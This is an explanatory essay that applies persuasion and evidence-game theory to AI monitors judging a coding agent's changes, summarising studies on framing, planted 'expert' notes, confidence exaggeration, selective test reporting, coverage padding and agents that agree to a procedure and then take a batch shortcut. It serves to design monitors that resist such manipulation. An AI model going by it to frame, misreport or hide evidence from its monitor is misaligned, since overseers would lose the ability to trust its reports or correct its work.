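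This result offers a defender little protection, because it concerns the worst cases among problems with many states and actions. With two states, the prior is a single number, and the agent can find the thresholds with a simple calculation. An agent with a list of 50 possible introductions can also evaluate all 50, and Dütting and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

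When the sender chooses the frame and the scheme together, its best payoff changes continuously with the judge's prior, as in the table above. For any one frame, the best scheme is still the solution to a linear programme. The objective uses the true prior, because that determines how often each state occurs, while the obedience constraints use the subjective one. If x sound changes and y unsound ones carry the note, the condition for approval changes from x ≥ y to

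0.4 (x/300) ≥ 0.6 (y/700).

To search over frames as well, the paper's algorithm considers only priors whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, where n is about 4 log(number of actions)/ε². It solves the linear programme for each prior and keeps the best result. The sender then gets at least its optimal payoff, provided the judge will follow recommendations that are up to ε worse for the judge than its best action. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is longer than polynomial time but much shorter than exponential time. It is not known whether the exact problem is hard.

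Continuity helps both sides. The agent needs only a rough idea of how the monitor responds to a frame, since a small error does it little harm if it leaves a margin. If the judge is a language model that the agent can query, the agent can also measure the response directly. But a defence that only halves the effect of the frame is still useful, because bringing the monitor's prior back from 0.4 to 0.35 saves about 90 correct decisions. With a fixed suite, the same defence might save none or remove the whole problem, depending on where the threshold lies. It is probably better to take the choice of tests away from the agent and pick a suite that leaves the monitor far from any threshold.

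Wording can also move a prior only so far. Dütting and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 write slogans and descriptions for a fictional outdoor clothing brand, and used GPT-5.2 to estimate what buyers would believe. Its estimates for an existing brand's text were close to the beliefs of 55 human participants. The search found text that scored higher than the starting text, but never reached the score that would have been possible if wording could produce any prior.

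### Frames that merge different states

A frame can also affect which states the judge tells apart. *Information Design with Frame Choice* (Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, 2024) describes a bank adviser who always wants a household to take a floating-rate loan. Interest rates may stay low (30%), rise mildly (65%) or rise sharply (5%). Compared with a fixed-rate loan, the floating one gains the household 1 if rates stay low, but costs it 1 after a mild rise and 10 after a sharp one. If the household distinguishes all three cases, the adviser can sell the floating loan 60% of the time, but never before a sharp rise. If the household groups both rises together as "high rates" and pictures a mild one, the adviser can recommend the floating loan before every sharp rise without arousing suspicion, and sells it 70% of the time.

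A monitor with a single category for faulty code could make the same mistake. If it treats every fault as a minor bug, the agent can recommend all its most dangerous changes for approval.

But teaching the judge finer distinctions can make its decisions worse. If the household's idea of "high rates" gives a weight of one quarter to a sharp rise, the household is so wary that the adviser succeeds only 57% of the time. Explaining the difference between the two kinds of rise would increase this to 60%, and all the additional floating loans would be mistakes. A designer who splits one item of a monitor's rubric into two should therefore test the monitor again, even though the new rubric is more accurate.

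### Whether AI judges respond to frames

In an experiment close to the coding example, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (*Words Speak Louder Than Code*, 2026) asked eight language models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, keeping the code fixed while changing the text around it. One version could attribute the code to a principal security engineer and another to a newly hired junior developer. They measured how far verdicts moved between a reassuring and an alarming version. The wording of the task had the largest average effect (33.2%), followed by an earlier scan result (23.5%) and the author's reputation (18.4%). Some models moved in the unexpected direction for the last two.

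The context changed how often the models flagged code, but did not make them better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together, by nearly the same amount. A shift in either the prior or the threshold for flagging would produce roughly this pattern. The two shifts have the same effect on the decisions of a monitor that only approves or blocks, so the calculation above applies to both.

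Persuasive wording has a smaller measured effect when judges mark mathematics. Hwang, Lee and colleagues added techniques such as flattery and appeals to authority to otherwise identical answers in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), and judges raised their scores for wrong solutions by up to 8% on average. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 samples in which adversarial comments in code had no significant effect on frontier models.

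Framing can mislead a judge even when it can run the code. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to inspect an agent's finished work, then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident in a verdict. This supposed verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge had reached without the note. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. A Bayesian would reasonably give some weight to a real expert's opinion, but in 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note anyway.

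The note had the most effect in the judge's system prompt or in a final user message. It had about half as much effect in the middle of the record of the agent's work, where an agent could most easily plant one. On most of the datasets, judges were easier to push into failing good work than into passing bad work. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software fixes and the dataset most like the coding example. For one judge, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. Adding a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut these shares to 5% and 12%.

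A judge also brings beliefs from its training. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether these beliefs change what AI agents conclude from identical data. Yang first measured the agents' beliefs by having them compare pairs of propositions, for instance whether alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination is more likely to cause throat cancer. Four agents then analysed synthetic datasets described as being about medicine, elections or geopolitics. The numbers were the same under each description. There were ten versions of each dataset and five runs per combination, for a total of 1,800 runs.

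In the medical data, the exposure did cause cancer. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found the effect when the exposure was labeled alcohol, but usually missed it when the label was vaccination. GLM-5.2 found it in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs, a gap of 88 percentage points. The gap narrowed to 72 points when the task description specified exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified which variables came after the exposure. However, the label did not affect GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions in medicine or geopolitics, and had only a limited effect on them for elections.

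A Bayesian should demand stronger evidence for a less likely claim, so agents can reach different conclusions from the same data without making a mistake. Yang therefore also looked at how the agents analysed the data. Adjusting for variables measured after the exposure, such as follow-up visits, hid the harm in these data. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred such an analysis in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. In a second dataset, the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. There, Gemini and GLM-5.2 sometimes preferred the adjustment for alcohol (12% and 20% of runs) but never for vaccination, the reverse of their earlier pattern. They seem to have chosen the method partly by its result. Yang calls this evidence suggestive. If the agents did choose this way, Dütting and colleagues' model understates the problem, because its judge starts from the wrong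 prior but weighs the evidence correctly, whereas these agents also let the prior affect how they weigh the evidence.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, had 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. In one example, the bare claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1, and the bare claim that it cannot scored 6. Human raters gave both 1, since neither offers any argument. Across models, the average gap between harmful claims or misinformation and their negations reached 3.4 points. None of the four prompts tested removed the bias, including one with instructions to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement. In 88% of the high scores the researchers examined for unsupported claims, the model had acknowledged the lack of evidence.

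Training can change how a judge rates arguments without giving it any knowledge of the facts. Zahraei and colleagues showed this by inventing a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so that the judge could not be favouring claims about him because they were true. They trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him, and its rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These were the most striking cases, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 2 points. A coding agent could take advantage of such training by describing its work in terms the monitor already associates with quality.

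### Having the judge answer first

If the submission distorts the judge's reasoning, the judge could work out its own answer before using the submission. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers from a model optimised to win the judge's approval. When the judge saw the submitted answer and was told to recompute the solution independently, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the submission still visible, it accepted 1.2%. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the submission, and then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

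A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on the problems the sender got wrong. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. Its actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times higher, so its recomputation must have depended on the answer it was reading.

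*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations made the judge commit to an answer first, and nine used the ineffective instruction to work through the problem with the submission in view. Gozel then had Claude Sonnet 5 write batches of short programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. In each round, Gozel kept the two programs with the best combined score from the judge and a set of visible tests, and used them to produce the next batch.

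On a task about merging number intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well with the standard judge but failed hidden tests. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. Committing first reduced both figures to zero. On a second task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, committing first increased the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to this task was wrong, so the search favoured programs that shared its mistake. Zhou found the same weakness in small judges. When choosing among 16 programs, a model of 1.7 billion parameters overrated its choices more if it committed first, while a model of 8 billion parameters improved.

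Gozel suggests first checking whether the judge can do the task, by having it solve each problem three times and running hidden tests on its answers. This cost about 15 pence for the larger judge. Neither of the two judges ever solved the duration task, where committing first did harm. But the larger judge solved the interval task only once in three attempts, so its success there may have been partly luck. The study covered only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the advice to test the judge first is still sound. Testing would also have shown that a smaller, cheaper judge was better at the interval task.

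For the 1,000 code changes, the monitor cannot look for an exact match, because a sound change can take many forms. It could instead record a verdict from the code alone and not change it in response to the agent's description. If this verdict is right 85% of the time for sound and unsound changes alike, the monitor approves 255 sound changes and 105 unsound ones and makes 850 correct decisions. Its accuracy must exceed 70% to do better than blocking everything, and about 53% to do better than the framed monitor.

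These figures assume that the agent doesn't adapt to the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor consistently misses one kind of fault, an agent selected or trained for approvals will tend to produce more of that kind, and the monitor's accuracy will fall. The figures also assume that the verdict is binding. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) warns that later interaction can change a judge's decision, so an agent that is allowed to reply to a refusal gets another chance to frame its case to the monitor.

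Committing first also does not protect against frames that reach the judge with the task itself. Yang's agents did their own analysis and had no submission to copy, but the label on the data still changed what they found. Similarly, a monitor that reads the agent's account of the project before forming its own verdict has already been exposed to the frame. Removing such text may work better than warning the monitor about it. *Trusting the Tool* describes a study of misleading code comments in which separating the code from comments the model could not verify worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

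## Choosing the rule by which the judge approves

If the monitor approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be sound, the agent provides only enough evidence to reach 50%. To demand more, the operator could publish a rule before the agent chooses its tests. Under this rule, the monitor approves a change only if its posterior probability that the change is sound is at least some threshold t.

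### Raising the threshold

Let p be the prior and q the share of changes that win approval. Each approved change has a posterior of at least t, and no posterior is below zero, so the average posterior is at least qt. The average must also equal p, which gives

q ≤ p/t.

The agent reaches this limit by putting its note on every sound change and on just enough unsound ones to bring the posterior down to t. If t is no higher than p, the monitor approves everything even without a note. In the coding example, the agent gets 300/t approvals, of which 300 are sound and 300(1 − t)/t are unsound. Unsound approvals fall from 300 at a threshold of 0.5 to about 33 at 0.9. At a threshold of 1, the monitor approves only when it is certain, so the agent's best strategy is to reveal everything, and no unsound change is approved.

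The same formula follows from a calculation in *Bayesian Persuasion Followed by Receiver's Mechanism Design* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2021) for a judge whose own payoffs make it cautious. A judge that loses nine times as much from a wrong approval as it gains from a right one does best with a threshold of 0.9. By publishing that threshold, the operator makes the monitor act as if it had those payoffs, although the monitor's actual payoffs still give both kinds of mistake equal weight.

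A high threshold also limits the damage from framing. The agent's introduction, which raised the monitor's prior from 0.3 to 0.4, added 167 unsound approvals at a threshold of 0.5 but would add only about 19 at 0.9.

### When the evidence cannot reach the threshold

These figures assume that the agent can prove that a change is sound when it chooses. Suppose instead that the best test suite available passes 272 of the 300 sound changes and 48 of the 700 unsound ones. A change that passes is then 85% likely to be sound, and the agent can't show anything that would raise that figure. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 therefore blocks all 1,000 changes and is right about 700 of them, the same result as if the agent had shown it no evidence.

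| Threshold | Unsound approvals, if proof is possible | Correct decisions, if proof is possible | Correct decisions, if evidence stops at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| 0.70 | 129 | 871 | 857 |
| 0.80 | 75 | 925 | 905 |
| 0.85 | 53 | 947 | 924 |
| 0.90 | 33 | 967 | 700 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1,000 | 700 |

Setting the threshold slightly too high loses far more correct decisions than setting it slightly too low. A threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.85 loses about 19, while one even slightly above 0.85 loses 224. An operator who is unsure how good the evidence can be should therefore choose a threshold somewhat below its best guess.

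If the operator knew exactly which suites the agent could run, it could instead name the best one and block everything unless the agent used it. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) calls this kind of rule "shoot-the-agent" and shows that it gets the judge the best result the available evidence allows, but can do great harm if the judge is wrong about what the sender can provide.

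The recommended rule for a judge that knows neither the sender's bias nor its evidence is a quota. The monitor fixes in advance how many changes it will approve, and the agent's evidence determines only which ones. Rules are judged by their worst-case regret, the largest possible gap between what the judge gets and what it could have got had it known the sender's bias and available evidence. In the coding example, a monitor that does what seems best each time has a worst-case regret of 300 correct decisions, because the agent may be able to prove everything and still leave the monitor no better off than if it had blocked every change. The best quota is about 225 approvals, with a worst-case regret of about 90.

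This result depends on what Bergemann and colleagues call partial alignment: the sender must care to some extent about the judge's payoff, whatever preferences it also has over the judge's actions. Once the quota has fixed the number of approvals, such an agent has an incentive to show the best evidence it has. But an agent that wanted only approvals would not care which changes were approved, and might show nothing. The monitor would then have to pick 225 changes at random and would be right about only 610, fewer than if it blocked them all. A quota also has to be revised when the agent's work improves, because a limit of 225 would block most of the sound changes from an agent that got half its work right.

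### Keeping to the rule

If the agent responds to a threshold of 0.9 as expected, changes with the note are 90% likely to be sound and the others are certainly unsound, so the monitor would make the same decisions without the rule. The rule is harder to keep if the agent acts as though the monitor won't enforce it. Suppose the agent picks a laxer test suite that passes all 300 sound changes and 200 unsound ones. Each of these 500 changes is then 60% likely to be sound. If the monitor blocks them, as the rule requires, it makes 100 fewer correct decisions than if it approves them. If it approves them, the agent learns that the real threshold is still 0.5.

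The judge can't repair this by designing a better rule after seeing the evidence. Yamashita and Zhu let the judge do this, for example by offering the sender a menu of decisions. They prove that the judge gains nothing if the sender's payoff depends only on the decision and no two decisions are equally good for the sender. An agent with a faulty change wants approval just as much as one with a sound change, so both would choose the same item from any menu. The operator has to fix the rule before the agent chooses its evidence.

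An AI judge can keep to a rule more easily than a human judge can, because an operator can put the threshold in ordinary software that reads the judge's probability and decides. The operator can still edit that software, and will be under pressure to do so when 500 probably useful changes are waiting. An operator may also relax its tests as it comes to trust an agent. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who tests a new worker during a probation period, when a bad worker can fake good results at a cost. An employer who can commit to a test in advance keeps it the same throughout, even when nearly certain what kind of worker it has. An employer who cannot commit either reaches the right decision after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake.

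### Approving on the agent's stated confidence

So far, the coding agent has known which of its changes were sound. A real agent may only have an estimate of how likely a change is to be sound, and an operator may ask for that estimate and let the agent proceed if it is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) work out the best approval rule for this case in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*.

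In their model, the agent reports a confidence r, and its real chance of being right is c. It loses points under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure). On average, exaggerating from c to r costs the agent (r − c)². An approval is worth k to the agent, measured in the same points. If the rule approves a report of r with probability A(r), the agent chooses r to maximise

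k A(r) − (r − c)².

To avoid a sharp cutoff, an operator might let the approval probability rise in a straight line with the report, A(r) = a + br. The agent then reports c + kb/2, so every report is too high by the same amount. If k is 0.04 and the approval probability equals the report, the exaggeration is only 0.02. But a change that is 30% likely to be sound is still approved 32% of the time, and one that is 80% likely to be sound is approved only 82% of the time. The monitor is meant to always block the first and always approve the second, which no straight-line rule can do.

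With the step in the right place, a step rule can lead the monitor to exactly the decisions it would make if it knew c. The monitor wants to approve every change with c of at least 0.5, so it should set the required report at 0.5 + √k, which is 0.7 in this example. An agent with c = 0.5 loses 0.04 by claiming 0.7 and gains 0.04 from the approval, so it is just willing to exaggerate. An agent with c = 0.45 would lose about 0.06 by claiming 0.7, so it reports honestly and the monitor blocks the change. Every agent with c between 0.5 and 0.7 still overstates its confidence.

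This works only if k is at most (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. If k were 0.36, every agent with c of at least 0.4 would be willing to claim complete certainty, and no threshold could keep out those with c below 0.5. The paper proves that a linear rule is never optimal when k is below the limit, but leaves open which rule is best above it. The limit is much lower for a more cautious judge. If the judge wants to approve only changes that are at least 90% likely to be sound, k can be at most 0.01, so the penalty for a confident mistake must be at least 100 times the value of an approval.

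The result needs several other assumptions:

- The judge commits to its rule first and knows k.
- The agent knows its chance of success exactly and cannot switch to an easier version of the task.
- Approval is worth the same on every task. If it isn't, there may be no single threshold that works.
- The agent's score includes the tasks on which the judge refused approval.

The last of these would be expensive for code, since someone would have to find out whether each blocked change was sound.

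The trilemma in the title is that an agent whose chance of success on some tasks is below the threshold cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and also win approval every time. This follows almost directly from the definitions. To study the exaggeration, Lovén and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, and kept the answer with the highest payoff. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. With a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the answers kept on tasks where the model's accuracy was below the threshold had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. When approval earned nothing, selection halved the Brier error instead. Because the researchers applied the payoff formula themselves, the experiment shows which answers score highest under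 such a reward, but not that a model would learn to exaggerate in training.

Exaggeration is more harmful when agents compete for a fixed number of places. In simulations for *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a platform chose the agents with the highest reports. Agents that could reach the cutoff by exaggerating gained from doing so in 100% of cases. Adding a Brier score reduced this to 28%, but not to zero, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is very small and a place is worth a lot. Only a scheme with audits, which a later section covers, brought it to zero.

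Lovén and colleagues suggest taking the confidence report from a separate critic that earns nothing from approvals. The critic would have no incentive to exaggerate, but it would need as much information about the agent's chance of success as the agent has. Small errors by the critic would also lead the judge to approve some bad work near the threshold.

A pass mark above the true standard is also best when agents can falsify a test's inputs. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) recounts a 2022 result by Perez-Richet and Skreta that the best test may set its standard so high that even qualified agents have to falsify something to pass. They called this "productive falsification". But an honest agent loses approvals it deserves, for example when it reports its true confidence of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7.

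### Leaving some cases to discretion

A fixed rule can fail even if nobody relaxes it, because the agent may respond to it in more than one way. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) models an agent that sends cheap talk and cares only about the judge's action. A rule that obtains honest answers must therefore make all answers equally good for the agent. The agent then loses nothing by answering at random, so a fully committed judge can guarantee itself no more than it would get without communication.

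Iakovlev's remedy is to bind the judge only some of the time. Suppose the judge gives each change a score from 0 to 1. In half of all cases, chosen at random, software gives 1 if the agent says "sound" and 0 if it says "faulty". In the other half, a reviewer interprets the message and gives whatever score seems right. The agent will use both messages only if they bring the same average score. Since the software gives "sound" a full point more than "faulty", the reviewer must give "faulty" a full point more than "sound". The reviewer will do that only if certain that "faulty" means sound and "sound" means faulty, in which case the agent's message fully reveals whether the change is sound.

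In this version the reviewer is always right and the software is always wrong. The operator can reduce the loss by automating more cases and narrowing the gap between the software's two scores. With 99% automation, a gap of about 0.01 is enough to balance the reviewer's influence. The operator must send some cases to the reviewer, but their share can be arbitrarily small. Iakovlev's reviewer is human, but a second AI judge that updated correctly would play the same role.

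The judge gains from learning the truth only if it has two responses that are equally good for the agent but suit different states, because the software must still give the agent almost the same payoff after each message. In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor scores a bank that dislikes risk. If 30% of banks have high standards, the best fixed rule gives a bank that claims high standards a 21% chance of the top score and otherwise zero. A bank that admits to low standards gets a guaranteed score of about 0.05, which it values as much as that gamble. If banks answer honestly, this rule raises the auditor's payoff from 0.70 to 0.73. The coding monitor has no such pair, because its agent cares only about the chance of approval. The monitor would have to approve sound and unsound changes equally often, so it could do no better than block them all.

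Where there is something to gain, the guaranteed gain can be small. In an example with an insurer and three types of customer, the insurer gets about 0.21 without communication, at best 0.27 with full commitment, and a guaranteed 0.23 with partial commitment. To guarantee 0.23, the insurer asks only one yes-or-no question, because more possible answers would give the customer more ways to mislead. The guarantee also excludes the case in which the agent always sends the same message, which no rule of this kind can prevent. For a designer, the paper is more useful as evidence that full automation has a weakness than as a guide to building a monitor.

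### Weighting scores that agents can inflate

Many judges calculate a score from measurable features of the work instead of relying on a message. Suppose a monitor estimates the quality of code from its test coverage, the share of the code that the agent's tests run. An agent can inflate its coverage with tests that check nothing. Because some agents do this more than others, the monitor can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every agent's coverage, and high coverage may mean either good code or many such tests.

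Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why the judge should then give coverage less weight than the data seem to justify. In their simplest example, an agent's natural coverage equals its quality. Quality and the tendency to pad each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the monitor's estimate rises by β for each unit of coverage, an agent with padding tendency g adds βg to its coverage. After the monitor corrects for the average amount of padding, its mean squared error is

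(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from paying too little attention to real differences in quality, and the second is the error from padding.

| How the designer chooses the weight | β | Error once agents respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores coverage | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits it to data from before agents padded | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits it until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
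| Refits once more after that | 0.74 | 0.37 |

A designer who trusts the original data does no better than one who ignores coverage altogether. Retraining the judge on fresh data each time the agents adapt leads to a weight of 0.68 on coverage, which best fits the data that it produces. Lowering the weight slightly from there barely worsens the fit, because the error curve is flat at that point. But even this small change reduces padding, so the total error falls.

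The best weight, β = 0.59, is hard to keep to. Agents pad less at that weight, so a regression on the new data would give 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26 until the agents responded, and then the error would rise to 0.37. A team that routinely retrains its judge on recent data would make this mistake without noticing.

The best weight is always below the one that repeated refitting produces, though it can exceed the weight in the original data. If weaker agents pad more and padding is mild, the gap in coverage between good and bad agents shrinks, and the best weight can be above 1. The advice to use a lower weight can also reverse if the designer values the ability to game the score, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in its courses. The analysis covers only linear rules.

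When the rule uses several features, the designer can show the judge only a total score, so that the judge can't undo the rule. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds that the best such score underweights some features to discourage manipulation and overweights others to keep the score right on average. A judge that sees only this score can do no better than accept it, although it would want to reweight the features if it saw them. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, similarly find several settings in which the best rule needs only a score, and a third party who has made no commitment can make the decision.

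Ball's example has two equally accurate features, and agents differ twice as much in their ability to inflate the second. A judge that sees both features gives them weights of about 0.34 and 0.28. If the judge sees only a score, the best score uses weights of 0.35 and 0.27. A judge that could commit to its decisions would use 0.33 and 0.26. If quality has a variance of 1, the mean squared errors are about 0.377, 0.376 and 0.375, respectively. Hiding the features barely reduces the error here, because most of it comes from noise that the features would have even if nobody inflated them. A designer would gain more from a feature that agents cannot inflate than from better weights.

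## Requiring evidence that can be checked

Agents cannot inflate some features, such as a test log that the monitor can reproduce. They can still leave results out of the log, but they gain nothing by doing so if the monitor responds correctly to missing results.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose every change goes through the same four tests, and the monitor scores each change by the number of tests it expects the change to have passed. Every number of passes from 0 to 4 is equally common. The agent wants high scores and can either show a change's results or say nothing. The monitor knows that the agent has the results.

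1. If the agent never showed any results, every change would score the average, which is 2. The agent would therefore gain by showing the results of changes with 3 or 4 passes.
2. Silence would then come only from changes with 0, 1 or 2 passes, so the monitor would lower the score for silence to 1. Now the agent would gain by showing the changes with 2 passes.
3. Silence would then mean 0 or 1 passes and score 0.5, so the agent would gain by showing the changes with 1 pass.
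4. Only changes with no passes would remain, and silence would score 0.

This is the unravelling argument of Grossman and Milgrom. It works for any number of grades, because whenever several grades receive the same average score, an agent with the best of them can raise its score by proving it has that grade. To learn every grade, the monitor only has to assume the worst when the agent is silent. It doesn't need to publish a rule or punish anyone.

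The argument fails if the monitor is unsure whether the agent has any evidence. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives the example of a dean who wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have favorable evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have unfavorable evidence and are worth 30. Professors with favorable evidence show it and get 90. Those with unfavorable evidence stay silent, and the dean cannot tell them from professors with no evidence, so the dean pays everyone who is silent the average of 50. Those hiding evidence get 20 more than they are worth, and those with none get 10 less on average. A monitor would similarly underrate honest agents that had no tests to show.

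The process also stops early if the agent loses points for showing results. If it lost 0.75 points in the example with four tests, it would not show the results for a change that passed only one test, because it would be left with 0.25 points and could get 0.5 by staying silent. An operator can avoid this by having the test environment attach the results automatically.

Finally, the monitor has to be sceptical of unreported changes. If it kept giving them the average score of 2, the agent would keep showing the good results and hiding the bad ones.

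### Three passes out of how many?

A monitor may know that the agent has test results but not how many. Suppose a sound change passes any given test with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.5, independently of the other tests. The agent submits a change with three passes. If it ran exactly three tests, the monitor's belief that the change is sound should rise from 0.3 to

(0.3 × 0.9³) / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.5³) = 0.219 / 0.306 ≈ 0.71.

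If the agent ran ten tests and picked three passes to show, the evidence is nearly worthless. A sound change is almost certain to pass at least three tests out of ten, but an unsound one does so 94.5% of the time. The posterior is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.945) ≈ 0.31.

The three results are genuine in both cases, and the monitor could reproduce each of them. A few hidden tests are enough to change the decision. The posterior is 0.57 with four tests in total and 0.46 with five, which is already too low for approval.

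| Tests run on each change | What the monitor sees and believes | Approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every result | 306 | 831 |
| 10 | Three chosen passes; believes only three tests ran | 962 | 338 |
| 10 | Three chosen passes; knows that ten tests ran | 0 | 700 |
| 10 | Every result | 317 | 941 |

Running seven more tests therefore helps the monitor a great deal if it sees all the results, but harms it greatly if it sees only three passes and assumes the agent ran no other tests. Once the monitor thinks it more than about 27% likely that an agent chose its three passes from ten hidden results, it should block every change that comes with three passes, including those from honest agents that ran only three tests.

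The remedy is to log every test and give the monitor the whole log. The environment that runs the tests should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out. The log should include reruns of tests that failed at first and tests that the agent wrote and later deleted. An agent could still try its code on another machine and bring over only the tests it knows will pass. It is therefore safer for the operator to choose the test suite, run it on the final code, and ignore results from elsewhere.

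### What an agent's words reveal about its actions

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) argues that no judge, human or AI, can reliably tell what an agent did from its words alone. If this is right, an operator without logs can't rely on asking the agent how many tests it ran. In the paper's main example, a user tells a model to open 50 files one at a time. The model agrees, then reads them all with a single batch command.

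Shin tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. With the default prompt, none followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. But when the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six complied at least 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, removing the batch tool raised compliance to 75%. These are older models, and even for them the problem was often easy to reduce.

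The argument that words cannot reveal the problem relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let b be what the agent did, y the text it wrote, and f(y) any verdict that a judge reaches from the text. Then

I(b; f(y)) ≤ I(b; y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. However capable the judge is, it cannot get more information about the agent's actions out of the text than the text contains.

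Shin proves that a judge cannot recover the part of an agent's behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. This is correct, but it is close to true by definition, and it doesn't establish how much the text reveals about the behaviour. If an agent writes "I ran every test" whether or not it did, the sentence contains no information about the tests. If each test prints a random code when it finishes and the agent has to list the codes, its report shows almost exactly which tests ran.

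How much ordinary reports reveal is therefore an empirical question, and Shin's evidence is thin. Nine people read the text of 29 sessions and chose among three verdicts. Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Random guessing would have got about five of these right, so the raters seem to have been too suspicious, and their errors don't show that the text was uninformative. Language models doing the same task were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best. A judge that called every session compliant would have been right 52% of the time. Scoring from the log of the agent's commands was at least 95% accurate, but Shin defines compliance by what is in that log, so high accuracy was almost guaranteed.

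Shin's conclusion is most convincing for an agent that was rewarded for approval during training. Such an agent has a reason to write the same reassuring report whatever it did, so the report is cheap talk. The operator can log the agent's actions, or demand details that the agent could not know without doing the work. Demanding details fails when a forbidden shortcut yields the same details, as reading files in a batch may.

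### When committing to a rule adds nothing

The strict threshold in the previous section helped the monitor because it led the agent to choose more informative tests. If the agent already has its evidence and only chooses what to show, the monitor often gains nothing from committing to a rule.

The dean's problem shows why. To get professors with bad news to reveal it, the dean would have to pay at least as much for bad news as for no evidence. But professors with bad news are worth 30 and those without evidence are worth 60, so any difference in pay would favor the less valuable group. The best the dean can do is pay both groups 50, which is also what happens without commitment. Hart and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When one type of agent passes itself off as another in equilibrium, the less valuable type is always the one pretending, and no rule can separate the two without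 paying the less valuable type more.

They also show by counterexample that the result needs each of these conditions:

- The agent can always reveal everything it has.
- If one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third.
- The agent reveals everything when this costs it nothing, and there is a tiny chance that it does so anyway.
- Every type of agent wants the reward to be as high as possible.
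- The judge's expected payoff is a smooth function of the reward with a single peak, whatever the judge believes.

A length limit on submissions could violate the first condition by preventing an agent from showing all its results. Hart and colleagues give an example that violates the fourth, in which professors with bad news want a salary close to 50, perhaps because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Suppose half of the professors have bad news and are worth 30, while the other half have no evidence and are worth 60. Without commitment, everyone is silent and gets 45, an error of 15 for each professor. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 70 for silence, professors with bad news are willing to reveal it, because both salaries are equally far from 50. The dean then pays them what they are worth and overpays the others by 10. The scheme needs commitment because, once the dean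 knows that the silent professors are worth 60, the dean would rather pay them 60 than 70.

For judges that only accept or reject, the result goes back to Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006). Hart and colleagues credit them with showing that the judge's best rule can also arise as an equilibrium, even when different agents can send quite different messages. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the idea to several agents. In the class of problems it studies, the judge gains nothing from commitment or from randomising its decisions. The judge also loses nothing by requiring a rule whose incentives hold whatever the agents believe about one another. The finding about randomising doesn't cover random checks, because a check gives the judge new information.

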